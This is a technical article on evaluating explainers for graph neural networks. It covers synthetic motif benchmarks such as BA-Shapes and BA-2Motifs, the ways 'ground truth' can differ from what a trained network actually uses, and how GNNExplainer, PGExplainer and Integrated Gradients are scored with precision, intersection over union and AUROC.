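# Checking Explanations of Graph Neural Networks: Ground-Truth Benchmarks and Model-Level Explanations

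## Graph neural networks and the two kinds of explanation

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node from those of its neighbours. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists particle physics, drug discovery, protein structure, road traffic and recommendation systems among the applications. A trained GNN outputs an answer, for instance that a molecule is toxic, without giving a reason. An explainer is a method for explaining a trained model's outputs. Many explainers now exist, but Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, see no consensus on what makes a graph explanation good. Much of the difficulty is that nobody can look up the right explanation, because the network's rule came from training and was not written by a programmer.

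### From a graph to a class score

A computer stores a graph with n nodes as two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node and holds data about that node, such as the element of an atom. If nothing distinguishes the nodes, every row can hold the same number, so only the shape of the graph carries information.

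In a simple example dataset, each graph is a random graph with a motif (a small graph pattern) attached to it. In half of the graphs the motif is a house, which is a square with a triangle on top (five nodes, six edges). In the other half it is a cycle of five nodes. The GNN has to classify each graph as "house" or "cycle". The two motifs differ by only one edge, since removing the edge shared by the square and the triangle turns a house into a five-node cycle.

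GNNs process such graphs by message passing. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, break a layer into three steps. The layer computes messages from the nodes' current representations, aggregates the messages that reach each node from its neighbours, and updates that node's representation with the result. The functions inside these steps vary from one architecture to another. Graph convolutional networks average over the neighbours, for example, while graph attention networks learn how much weight each neighbour gets, as Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. One of the simplest layers appears in a breast cancer classifier by Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*. For a node i with features xᵢ it computes

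mᵢ = the sum of xⱼ over all neighbours j of i

zᵢ = W₁mᵢ + W₂xᵢ + b

hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offset b. The last line, known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

For example, let nodes A, B and C form a path, A–B–C, and give each node the single feature 1. Suppose training has produced W₁ = 1, W₂ = 1 and b = −2.5. The table shows the result for the path and for the triangle formed by adding an edge between A and C.

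| | Path: A | Path: B | Path: C | Triangle: each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, sum over neighbours | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| z = m + 1 − 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| h, after ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

To classify the whole graph, the network merges the node representations into one, a step called pooling. Here it takes their mean. The result is the embedding, the vector that represents the whole graph just before classification. In this example the embedding is a single number, 1/6 for the path and 1/2 for the triangle. A final layer turns the embedding into a score for each class. With a weight of 6 and an offset of −2, the score for the class "triangle" is −1 for the path and 1 for the triangle. If the score for the class "path" stays at 0, the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities that sum to one, gives the class "triangle" a probability of 0.27 for the path and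 0.73 for the triangle.

Real networks differ mainly in size, with vectors of many entries as representations and several layers in sequence. In a second layer, A would receive from B a number that already depends on C, so with k layers each node's representation depends on nodes up to k steps away. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, write the model as f = H ∘ φ, where φ maps a graph to its embedding and H, the head, maps the embedding to class scores.

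"Class score" can mean the raw score before softmax or the probability after it. Wang and Shen use the raw score. The two can rank graphs differently. If one graph's raw scores for "house" and "cycle" are both higher than another's by the same amount, the two graphs have identical probabilities.

### A part of one graph, or patterns for a class

For a model f and an input graph G, an instance-level explanation is a subgraph S of G that an explainer identifies as responsible for f's prediction on G. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) obtains S by multiplying the adjacency matrix, entry by entry, with a mask of the same size. Some explainers also mask the node features. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, so it keeps or drops each edge, while a soft mask contains values in between, which rank the edges by importance. Getting a definite subgraph from a soft mask requires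 a cut-off. For one graph in the house collection, a good explanation might be the five nodes of its house and the six edges among them.

Class activation mapping, one of the older explainers in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, reads an explanation almost directly off the network's arithmetic by multiplying each node's final representation by the classifier's weights. On the path above, B gets 6 × 0.5 = 3, and A and C get 0. These scores account exactly for the class score, which is their average minus the offset of 2. But if A is deleted, the sum at B drops from 2 to 1, B's representation falls to zero, and the class score goes from −1 to −2. B's score therefore depended on A and C, even though they scored 0. Message passing mixes information between nodes before the classifier is applied, so a node's importance score can hide its dependence on other nodes.

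A model-level explanation is one or more graph patterns that describe what the model responds to when it assigns a class, regardless of the particular input graph. Saha and Bandyopadhyay formalise it as a set E = {M₁, …, Mₖ} for a class c, where each pattern M is supposed to capture something the classifier relies on to recognise that class. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020), the first model-level explainer for GNNs, aims to find the graph G that maximises P(f(G) = c), the probability that the model gives to the class. For the class "house", the result could be a house on its own, a triangle, or a dense graph that does not occur in the data. Many papers call instance-level explanations "local" and model-level explanations "global".

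The reasons for wanting patterns of this kind are mostly practical. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, someone who has trained a GNN to predict the effects of drugs would like to check its rules against chemistry. With instance-level explanations, an expert would have to do this one molecule at a time. Software can produce explanations far faster than anyone can read them, and Nerini and colleagues generated about two million for a single benchmarking study. Saha and Bandyopadhyay also point out that what holds for one instance may not hold for others, a problem that more reading time would not fully solve. If an explainer highlights the house in one graph, we still don't know what the model would do with a graph whose random part happens to contain a triangle.

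Model-level explanations have drawbacks too. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn that people may not understand the patterns, which might not exist in the real world, whereas an instance-level explanation at least consists of pieces of a real input. Model-level explanations are also less precise about any single prediction. The two kinds of explanation are better seen as complementary.

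### Three meanings of ground truth

Checking an explanation requires something to compare it with, usually called ground truth. Researchers use the term for three different things.

The labelling rule is the procedure a dataset's makers used to assign the labels. In the house collection, they attached a house and recorded the label "house". The motif they inserted, called the planted subgraph, serves as the reference explanation. The expert's reason is what a knowledgeable person would point to, such as the chemical group that makes a molecule harmful. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) obtained such reasons by converting film reviews into graphs and using the passages that people had marked as grounds for a positive or negative verdict. The model's rule is whatever regularity the trained network actually applies.

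The three-node network shows how far these can diverge, because we can see all its weights. If a dataset's makers label graphs by whether they contain a triangle, anyone looking at the graphs would give the same reason for the labels. The network classifies both the path and the triangle correctly, but it doesn't detect triangles. It calculates each node's number of neighbours minus 1.5, replaces negative results with zero, and averages over the nodes. In a ring of four nodes, every node has two neighbours, so the embedding is again 1/2 and the class score is again 1. The network therefore classifies the ring as "triangle", although the ring contains no triangle. An explainer that returned "the triangle" would match the labelling rule and the expert's reason, but it would be wrong about the network.

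The house collection may also let a network classify graphs without recognising the planted subgraph. A house has one more edge than a five-node cycle, so if the random parts all have the same numbers of nodes and edges, a network could in principle separate the classes by the average number of neighbours. No five-node subgraph would then be the reason for its decision. Rathee and colleagues argue that scoring against a planted subgraph is sometimes flawed because one cannot always guarantee that the GNN used that subgraph to reach its decision.

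An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relies on, whether or not people find it sensible. It is plausible if it agrees with what people would expect. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measures plausibility against a concept that an accurate GNN "is expected to have learned", though the GNN may have learned something else. Benchmarks compare explanations with the labelling rule or an expert's reason, so a benchmark score measures faithfulness only if the model relies on that same rule or reason.

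The assumption is attractive because a planted subgraph is definite and easy to produce. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the trained model what it was thinking about, which cannot be done. An alternative, the basis of fidelity scores, is to run the model on the explanation alone and see whether the prediction stays the same. However, a subgraph cut out of its surroundings may be so unlike the training data that the model's output on it means little. Nerini and colleagues reject planted answers altogether for their purposes. They argue that explanations have to reflect the model's behaviour, and that the model may have learned patterns that differ from the human-defined labels.

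That seems right for anyone who wants to audit a model, but Amara and colleagues distinguish these users from those who want to explain the phenomenon, i.e. the true labels. A biologist who runs an explainer on a cancer classifier to find cancer genes wants to explain the phenomenon, so the labelling rule is her proper target. A score that measures success at one of these goals can mislead when it is quoted as evidence of success at the other. A poor match with the reference is also ambiguous by itself, because the explainer may have misreported the model or may have correctly reported a model that learned something else. Rathee and colleagues therefore use agreement with human reasons to evaluate the GNN, not the explainer, and they object to calling such agreement "accuracy".

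### Models that explain themselves

So far the explainer has been a separate tool applied to a trained model with fixed weights, which is called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In one common design, an extractor e picks a subgraph of the input and a classifier g receives only that subgraph, so that f(G) = g(e(G)). The two parts are trained together. In another design, the score is a sum of separate contributions. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) presents a model whose reported contributions add up exactly to its score, treats faithfulness as following from this, and measures plausibility separately. However, the node contributions in the three-node path also added up exactly, so the important question is whether each term depends only on the part of the graph credited with it.

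In the extractor design, the classifier receives only the extracted subgraph, but that subgraph may still not be the reason for the prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the label depends only on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. An extractor can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then output the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not. The classifier can then predict every label correctly from the colour of that node, even though the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

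Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained three existing architectures to behave this way. On the coloured graphs, all three were at least 99% accurate while giving the irrelevant nodes as their explanation almost every time. Similar explanations also arose in ordinary training. In another experiment, they trained models to output explanations very close to the human-defined reference, and those models still relied on attributes that the explanations left out.

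## Building motif datasets with a known answer

Azzolin and colleagues knew that the green and violet nodes were irrelevant because they had written the labelling rule themselves. Many explainer benchmarks likewise consist of graphs built from scratch, so their makers know which part of each graph determines its label.

### The recipe

1. Generate a base graph, either by a random process or from a regular pattern such as a tree.
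2. Attach one or more motifs to nodes of the base graph.
3. Let the motif fix the label, which can belong to the whole graph or to each node.
4. Record the motif's nodes and edges as the reference explanation.

The PyTorch Geometric library's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.explainer_dataset* automates these steps. The user picks a base-graph generator, a motif and the number of copies to insert. The program returns the graph with two masks, one marking the nodes of the inserted motifs and the other marking their edges. A house that forms by chance in the base graph is therefore not part of the reference.

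The "BA" in many dataset names stands for Barabási–Albert, the usual random process for the base. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, proposed it to explain why networks such as the web have a few nodes with a huge number of links. The graph starts with a handful of nodes and grows one node at a time. Each new node brings m edges and connects them to m different existing nodes, choosing node i with probability

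kᵢ / (sum of kⱼ over all existing nodes j),

where kᵢ is the number of edges that node i already has. Take the path A–B–C again, with m = 1. B has two of the four edge ends, so the new node D joins B with probability 1/2, and A or C with probability 1/4 each. If D joins B, B now has three of six edge ends and A only one, so the next node picks B with probability 1/2 and A with probability 1/6. Nodes that get ahead early tend to stay ahead and become hubs. In a large graph, the share of nodes with k edges falls off as 2m²/k³.

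The choice of m strongly affects how much a planted motif stands out from the base graph. If m = 1 and growth starts from a single node, each new node attaches by one edge, so the base contains no cycles. With m = 5, the base contains many triangles and squares, so a planted house is much less conspicuous.

### Four datasets that label nodes

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the explainer of that name and four motif datasets. Each dataset is one large graph, and the GNN has to predict a class for every node.

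Ying and colleagues built BA-Shapes by attaching 80 five-node houses to randomly selected nodes of a 300-node BA graph, then adding random edges as noise. Nodes have no informative features. The four classes are the top of a house (80 nodes), the middle (160), the bottom (160) and the base graph (300). For a node in a house, the reference explanation is the six edges of that house. Top and bottom nodes both have two neighbours within the house, so a network can't separate them by counting those neighbours. It has to detect that both neighbours of a top node are middle nodes, while a bottom node has one middle and one bottom neighbour.

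The other three datasets vary this design. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives the nodes of each half features drawn from a different normal distribution. A node's class depends on both its role and its half, which makes eight classes. A good explanation therefore has to include the relevant feature as well as the house. Tree-Cycles replaces the BA graph with a balanced binary tree and the houses with six-node cycles. Tree-Grid uses the same tree but replaces the cycles with three-by-three grids.

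The sizes below come from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which rebuilt all four datasets. The paper counts each edge twice, once in each direction, so the edge counts in the table are half of the paper's.

| Dataset | Base | Motifs, as described | Nodes | Edges | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | BA graph | 80 houses | 700 | 2,055 | 4 |
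| BA-Community | two BA graphs | 160 houses | 1,400 | 4,460 | 8 |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree | 80 six-node cycles | 871 | 975 | 2 |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree | 80 three-by-three grids | 1,231 | 1,705 | 2 |

The node count of Tree-Cycles doesn't fit its description. A binary tree with eight levels below the root has 511 nodes. Adding 80 nine-node grids gives the expected 1,231, but adding 80 six-node cycles would give Tree-Cycles 991 nodes. It actually has 871, which corresponds to 60 cycles.

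BA-Shapes also appears to contain less noise than reported. Ying and colleagues give the number of random edges as 0.1N, which is 70 if N counts all the nodes and 30 if it counts only the base. PyTorch Geometric builds the base with m = 5. If the original dataset did too, the 295 nodes added to the five starting nodes bring five edges each, for 1,475 base edges. The houses contribute 480 more, and attaching each house by one edge adds another 80. These sum to 2,035 of the dataset's 2,055 edges, leaving only 20 random ones. Researchers should therefore count the edges in their own copy before claiming that an explainer copes with noise.

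Adding random edges tests whether an explainer can still pick out a motif when stray connections touch it, but not what happens when the motif is damaged. The reference explanation also stays the same even if a stray edge changes how the network classifies a node.

The choice of base affects how much of the motif a network needs to recognise. In BA-Shapes with m = 5, nearly every base node has at least five neighbours, because it arrived with five edges. A house node has two or three, plus the occasional attachment or random edge. A network can tell houses from base largely by counting neighbours, and needs the shape of the house only to tell apart the roles inside it. Counting also helps in Tree-Cycles, where most cycle nodes have two neighbours and most tree nodes have three, or one if they are leaves. It works less well in Tree-Grid, where the node in the middle of each side of a grid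 has three neighbours, like an inner node of the tree. Ying and colleagues call Tree-Grid the hardest of the four.

Larger motifs test whether an explainer can recover a structure that extends well beyond a node's immediate neighbours, but the reference explanation can then extend beyond the range of the network's messages. Luo and colleagues explained three-layer networks, so messages travel at most three steps. Opposite corners of a three-by-three grid are four steps apart, so no message from one reaches the other unless a random edge creates a shortcut. The reference for a corner node still includes the two edges at the far corner. *PGM-Explainer* (2020) adds a dataset in which one neighbour is never enough to determine a node's role, which addresses another limitation of the original motifs. The network has to combine information from several neighbours non-linearly, and the explainer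 has to capture that.

Three of the four datasets are still in use. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks Enabling Multiple* (2026) uses BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles for its synthetic node-classification tests. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) includes Tree-Grid but labels nodes as corner, edge, centre or tree instead of the original two classes, so its results are not directly comparable with older ones. BA-Community appears in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), but evidence of more recent use is lacking.

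### BA-2Motifs, which labels whole graphs

The house collection in the previous section is the BA-2Motifs dataset, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its random parts are BA graphs, and each graph is a separate example with one label.

Sources disagree about how many graphs BA-2Motifs contains. Luo and colleagues give 800 in their description but 1,000 in their table of statistics, and *MotifExplainer* (2022) repeats the 800. The downloadable files contain 1,000. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*, which uses a copy from the official implementation, and DGL's *BA2MotifDataset* both list that number. The 800 may be the size of the training set, since *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) splits the data into 800 graphs for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

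The class numbers can also cause confusion because they differ between papers. Luo and colleagues describe houses as class 0 and cycles as class 1, whereas the *Completion-Aware Framework* paper has them the other way round. It helps to look at a few graphs from "class 0" before using a model-level explainer to find the pattern behind it.

The average graph has 25 nodes and 25.49 edges, so the base must be a tree (m = 1) and the motif must contain the only rings in the graph. A connected graph of 25 nodes without rings has 24 edges. A five-node cycle adds one ring, for 25 edges, and a house adds two, for 26, so an even mix averages 25.5. The reference explanation is therefore unambiguous, because no other house or cycle can occur by accident. A network could still take the alternative route described earlier, since the average number of neighbours is 2.00 in a cycle graph and 2.08 in a house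 graph. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a three-layer network that received the same feature value for every node classified all the test graphs correctly, which it could have done by either route.

Because the two motifs are so similar, researchers can also disagree about the right explanation. The recipe marks all six edges of the house, but *QGShap* (2025) singles out the one edge that distinguishes a house from a five-node cycle and explicitly tests whether it is found. Both choices are defensible, since the makers planted all six edges but only that one separates this class from the other. If the other class contained plain trees, a network could tell the classes apart by detecting any ring, so the choice of the second motif partly determines what a network has to learn about the first.

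Recent variants change the motifs. The *Completion-Aware Framework* paper adds a third class with a five-node clique, in which every pair of nodes shares an edge. It also has a four-class version that includes a four-node clique. More classes make it harder for a network to succeed with a single yes-or-no feature, but a clique is so dense that the network could recognise it from its edge count.

Another variant, BA-2Motifs-3classes, tests incomplete motifs. Its makers removed one random edge from the motif in a third of the graphs and put these graphs in a separate class. This design seems flawed, because a house that loses the edge shared by its square and triangle becomes an intact five-node cycle. Unless the makers excluded that edge, about one in six of the broken houses has the same motif as the cycle class but a different label. No network could classify these graphs reliably, and any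 explanation that attributed their label to the motif would be wrong.

BA-2Motifs is still a standard choice. At least five papers from 2025 or 2026 use it: *QGShap*, *Beyond Message Passing*, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, the *Completion-Aware Framework* paper and the comparative study of counterfactual explainers.

### One motif or several

With one motif per graph, an explainer that finds it has found everything there is to find. This is convenient for scoring, but many real classes have more than one possible cause. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) therefore ties each of two labels to two motifs, in a dataset called BA-4motifs. (The four-class dataset from the *Completion-Aware Framework* paper has almost the same name, BA-4Motifs, but a different design.)

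A graph can contain two motifs that each suffice for its label. Many explainers look for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, so once they have one motif, including the other makes the subgraph larger without adding information. *Factorized Explainer* proves that, for a perfect classifier and a version of this objective, the optimal explanation is just one of the motifs present. The paper therefore measures how much of the motifs an explainer covers. An explainer may score low on such a dataset because it optimizes its objective correctly.

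The label can also depend on which combination of motifs is present, as in BAMultiShapes. A dataset with a single planted motif cannot test whether an explainer identifies such a rule correctly.

### Backgrounds that predict the label

The datasets so far attach motifs without regard to the type of base, but in real data the motif and its background are rarely independent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, built Spurious-Motif to see what happens when the background also predicts the label. It contains 18,000 graphs, each with one of three motifs (a cycle, a house or a shape called a crane) and one of three bases (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label, but in the training set each motif is paired with one base. A graph gets its motif's paired base with probability b and each of the other two with probability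 (1 − b)/2.

Wu and colleagues used b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, along with a balanced version. At b = 0.9, a network that uses only the base classifies 90% of the training graphs correctly. In the test set, motifs and bases are paired at random, so the same network would classify only a third of the graphs correctly.

With ordinary training, test accuracy was 43.0% on the balanced version and fell to 39.7%, 38.9% and 33.6% as b rose, the last no better than guessing. Learning the base instead of the motif can't fully explain these scores, because accuracy was already poor on the balanced version, where bases and motifs weren't paired. Wu and colleagues had also made the test graphs much larger, with 88.7 nodes on average against 25.4 in training. Spurious-Motif therefore combines two difficulties, misleading pairings and larger test graphs, and its scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

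*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for how well GNNs perform on data unlike their training data, separates the two. Each version of its GOOD-Motif dataset has 30,000 graphs. The dataset uses the same three motifs, with five bases (wheel, tree, ladder, star and path). In the version closest to Spurious-Motif, houses are paired with wheels, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders. The training set has three parts, with correlation rates of 99%, 97% and 95%. The correlation is weak in the validation set and absent in the test set. Other versions introduce a new type of base at test time, or apply either kind of change to the size of the base instead of its type. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training.

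| Difference between training and test | Test graphs like the training graphs | Changed test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Base type no longer predicts the label | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| New base type | 92.6% | 68.7% |
| Base size no longer predicts the label | 91.7% | 70.8% |
| Larger bases | 92.3% | 51.7% |

Larger bases reduced accuracy the most, which supports the suspicion that size accounts for much of the trouble in Spurious-Motif. The first row is more surprising. The base predicted the label almost perfectly in training, yet the network still got 81.4% right once that correlation was removed, far more than the third it would get from the base alone. It must have learned a good deal from the motifs. A correlated background lets a network learn the wrong feature, but each trained network has to be checked to see whether it did. Without that check, we can't tell whether an explainer that highlights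 the wheel instead of the house is wrong or has correctly identified what the network uses.

Both datasets also rely on the assumption that the misleading part can be separated from the motif. Wu and colleagues describe a case where it can't. Each graph consists of several copies of one motif, usually linked in a line if the motif is a house and in a ring if it is a cycle. The misleading feature is then the arrangement of the motifs, and any subgraph that contains the arrangement also contains parts of the motifs.

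## Scoring an instance-level explanation against the planted subgraph

Most published scores set aside the question of what the network really uses. They treat the planted subgraph as the correct answer and measure how closely an explanation matches it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a GNN on the dataset.
2. Confirm that it classifies accurately.
3. Run the explainer on graphs or nodes that the network classifies correctly.
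4. Turn the explainer's importance weights into a subgraph, or keep them as a ranking.
5. Compare the result with the planted subgraph and average over many examples.

Step 2 matters because a network that failed to learn the task probably didn't learn the motif either. Luo and colleagues report 100% test accuracy on BA-2Motifs, but their Tree-Grid network reached only 92%, even on its training data. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, a comparative study by Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, required at least 95% training accuracy, which would have excluded that network.

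### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and looks for a small subgraph S that is enough to produce the prediction. The formal objective is to maximise mutual information, the amount by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about the predicted class Y:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = S)

H is entropy, which is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. H(Y) is constant because the network's weights are fixed, so the task is to find the S with the lowest H(Y | G = S). Trying every subgraph is impractical because a 26-edge house graph in BA-2Motifs has 2²⁶ sets of edges, about 67 million.

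GNNExplainer therefore uses a soft mask. It gives each edge a weight w between 0 and 1, which scales the messages along that edge, and adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. In its practical form, it minimises

−log P(y | masked graph) + λ₁ × (sum of the weights) + λ₂ × (sum of the weights' entropies)

where y is the class to be explained. The first term replaces the entropy of the prediction, which would also be low if a subgraph made the network certain of the wrong class. The second term penalises large explanations. The third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, because the entropy of a weight, −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w), is zero at both ends and highest at 0.5. Finally, a cut-off removes the edges with low weights.

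A second mask selects node features. GNNExplainer replaces masked features with values drawn from the data and checks how much the prediction changes. Setting a feature to zero would be a poor test of its importance, since its value may already be close to zero.

The table gives the value of the objective for the three-node network from the first section, with λ₁ = 0.05. Lower values are better. The entropy penalty is zero because every edge is either fully present or absent.

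| | All edges | One edge removed | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, classified as "triangle" | 0.46 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| Path, classified as "path" | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

For the triangle, the best explanation is the whole triangle. For the path, it is an empty graph, because removing edges makes the network more confident that the graph is a path. The empty graph accurately explains a network that outputs "path" whenever nodes have too few neighbours, but a benchmark whose reference explanation was the two edges of the path would score the empty graph zero.

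### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer repeats its optimisation for every prediction. PGExplainer, introduced by Luo and colleagues, keeps the same objective but trains one small neural network to produce the edge weights for all graphs. For an edge between nodes i and j, this network receives the GNN's final representations of i and j and outputs a number that determines how likely the edge is to belong to the explanation. If the task is to classify a node, the network also receives that node's representation. During training, PGExplainer samples soft masks from these probabilities and checks whether the GNN still makes the same predictions.

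Once trained, PGExplainer can explain a new graph without further optimisation. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting PGExplainer's training time. They left out the feature mask.

Because PGExplainer scores all edges with one shared network, it must give the same weight to any two edges whose endpoints have the same representations. If a graph contains two houses with identical surroundings, GNNExplainer can keep one and drop the other, but PGExplainer can't. This constraint should help when the reference contains several copies of a motif, but it is a drawback when only one of two similar-looking parts matters.

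### Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods need no search. They use the gradient of the class score, which measures how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each input. A plain gradient can miss an input's contribution because it is zero wherever the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire output.

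Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

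On a graph, Integrated Gradients can be applied to the node features or to the edges, raising their values gradually from zero. On the path A–B–C, raising the three node features from 0 to 1 increases the score for "triangle" from −2 to −1. It gives each node a third of that increase, whereas class activation mapping gave all the credit to B.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients by axioms, one of which is that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. They used axioms because every experimental test they could think of left it unclear whether a bad result came from the model, the attribution method, or artefacts of altering the data. But the axioms alone don't single out Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof that does so also fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.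 The user also has to choose the baseline, and for a graph it is not obvious that "no edges" is neutral.

### From weights to a score

Suppose an explainer assigns weights to the 26 edges of a house graph in BA-2Motifs, and we keep the six edges with the highest weights. Four of them belong to the house and two to the base. The house has six edges, so the explainer missed two.

- Precision is the share of selected edges that are in the reference: 4/6 = 0.67.
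- Recall is the share of reference edges that the explainer selected: 4/6 = 0.67.
- Intersection over union is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either: 4/8 = 0.5.

Precision and recall are equal here because we selected exactly as many edges as the house contains. This choice is common. For example, Ying and colleagues matched the size of their explanations on the synthetic datasets to that of the reference. But it gives the explainer a size that nobody would know for a real molecule, and other cut-offs can give quite different scores. The table assumes that the house edges are in positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 of the ranking.

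| Edges kept | House edges among them | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 26 | 6 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The same explanation can thus have a precision anywhere between 0.23 and 1. A fixed cut-off, such as keeping all weights above 0.5, doesn't solve this, because one explainer may give nearly every edge a weight above 0.5 and another hardly any, even if both rank the edges identically.

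AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff because it uses only the ranking of the edges. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. In the example, there are 6 × 20 = 120 pairs of a house edge and a base edge. The base edge ranks higher in nine of them, so AUROC is 111/120 = 0.925.

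That sounds much better than an intersection over union of 0.5, and the gap can be wider in larger graphs. If a graph has 500 edges outside the house, and 20 of them rank above all six house edges, AUROC is still 0.96, but the top six edges include no part of the house. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that the subgraph a user would see is right, so precision at a stated size is worth reporting as well.

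### How much the ranking depends on the network

Early comparisons usually tested explanations of only one type of network. In 2019, Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer scored 17.1% higher on average than the alternatives, which were a plain gradient method and the attention weights of a graph attention network, and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid. The attention weights came from a separately trained network, so that comparison didn't explain the same model. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. A year later, Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer improved on the best alternative by up to 24.7% on graph classification.

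Longa and colleagues tested how well such rankings hold up across eight architectures and six datasets. They count twelve explainers in most of the paper and ten in its conclusion. Both numbers make sense, because two of the gradient methods have separate versions for nodes and edges. Four of the datasets involve classifying graphs:

- Grid: does a three-by-three grid hang from the random base?
- Grid-House: are both a grid and a house present, or only one of them?
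- Stars: how many star-shaped motifs are there?
- House-Color: is the house of uniform colour blue or green?

The other two involve classifying nodes. One is BA-Shapes, and the other, Infection, asks how far a node is from the nearest infected one.

Longa and colleagues converted edge weights to node weights by averaging over the edges at each node, then calculated AUROC for the nodes. This makes explainers that weight edges comparable with those that weight nodes, but it loses information. An explainer could mark every edge of a house except the one that distinguishes it from a five-node cycle and still get a perfect score. The researchers also discarded explanations whose weights were nearly all equal, so some averages leave out cases where an explainer found nothing.

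The table shows their AUROC results on Grid. GraphConv uses the same kind of layer as the three-node network. GIN also sums over neighbours, while ChebNet gathers information from several steps away within one layer. Set2Set and MinCutPool use the same layers as the graph convolutional network (GCN) but pool the nodes differently. Of the two explainers that are new here, SubgraphX searches among connected subgraphs, and RG-Explainer builds a subgraph step by step using reinforcement learning. A dash means there is no score.

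| Explainer | GCN | GIN | ChebNet | Set2Set | MinCutPool | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.735 | 0.327 | – | 0.449 | 0.813 | 0.667 |
| PGExplainer | 0.407 | 0.295 | 0.935 | 0.703 | 0.771 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, edges | 0.528 | – | 0.837 | 0.209 | – | 0.975 |
| SubgraphX | 0.648 | 0.698 | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.698 | 0.858 |
| RG-Explainer | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.685 | 0.089 | – | 0.998 |

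Four different explainers rank first on at least one of the six architectures. RG-Explainer is almost perfect on GraphConv, but on Set2Set it ranks the base far above the grid. PGExplainer beats GNNExplainer on Set2Set but clearly loses to it on GCN. The networks were all at least 92% accurate, so differences in accuracy can't explain swings this large. MinCutPool, the network with 92% accuracy, stayed in the study despite the 95% rule. The study leaves out the graph attention network and GraphSAGE, another common architecture, because neither reached the required accuracy on Grid.

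The version of a method can affect the score as much as the choice of method. On GraphConv, Integrated Gradients scores 0.975 when applied to edges and 0.097 when applied to nodes. Grid has no informative node features, which probably puts the node version at a disadvantage.

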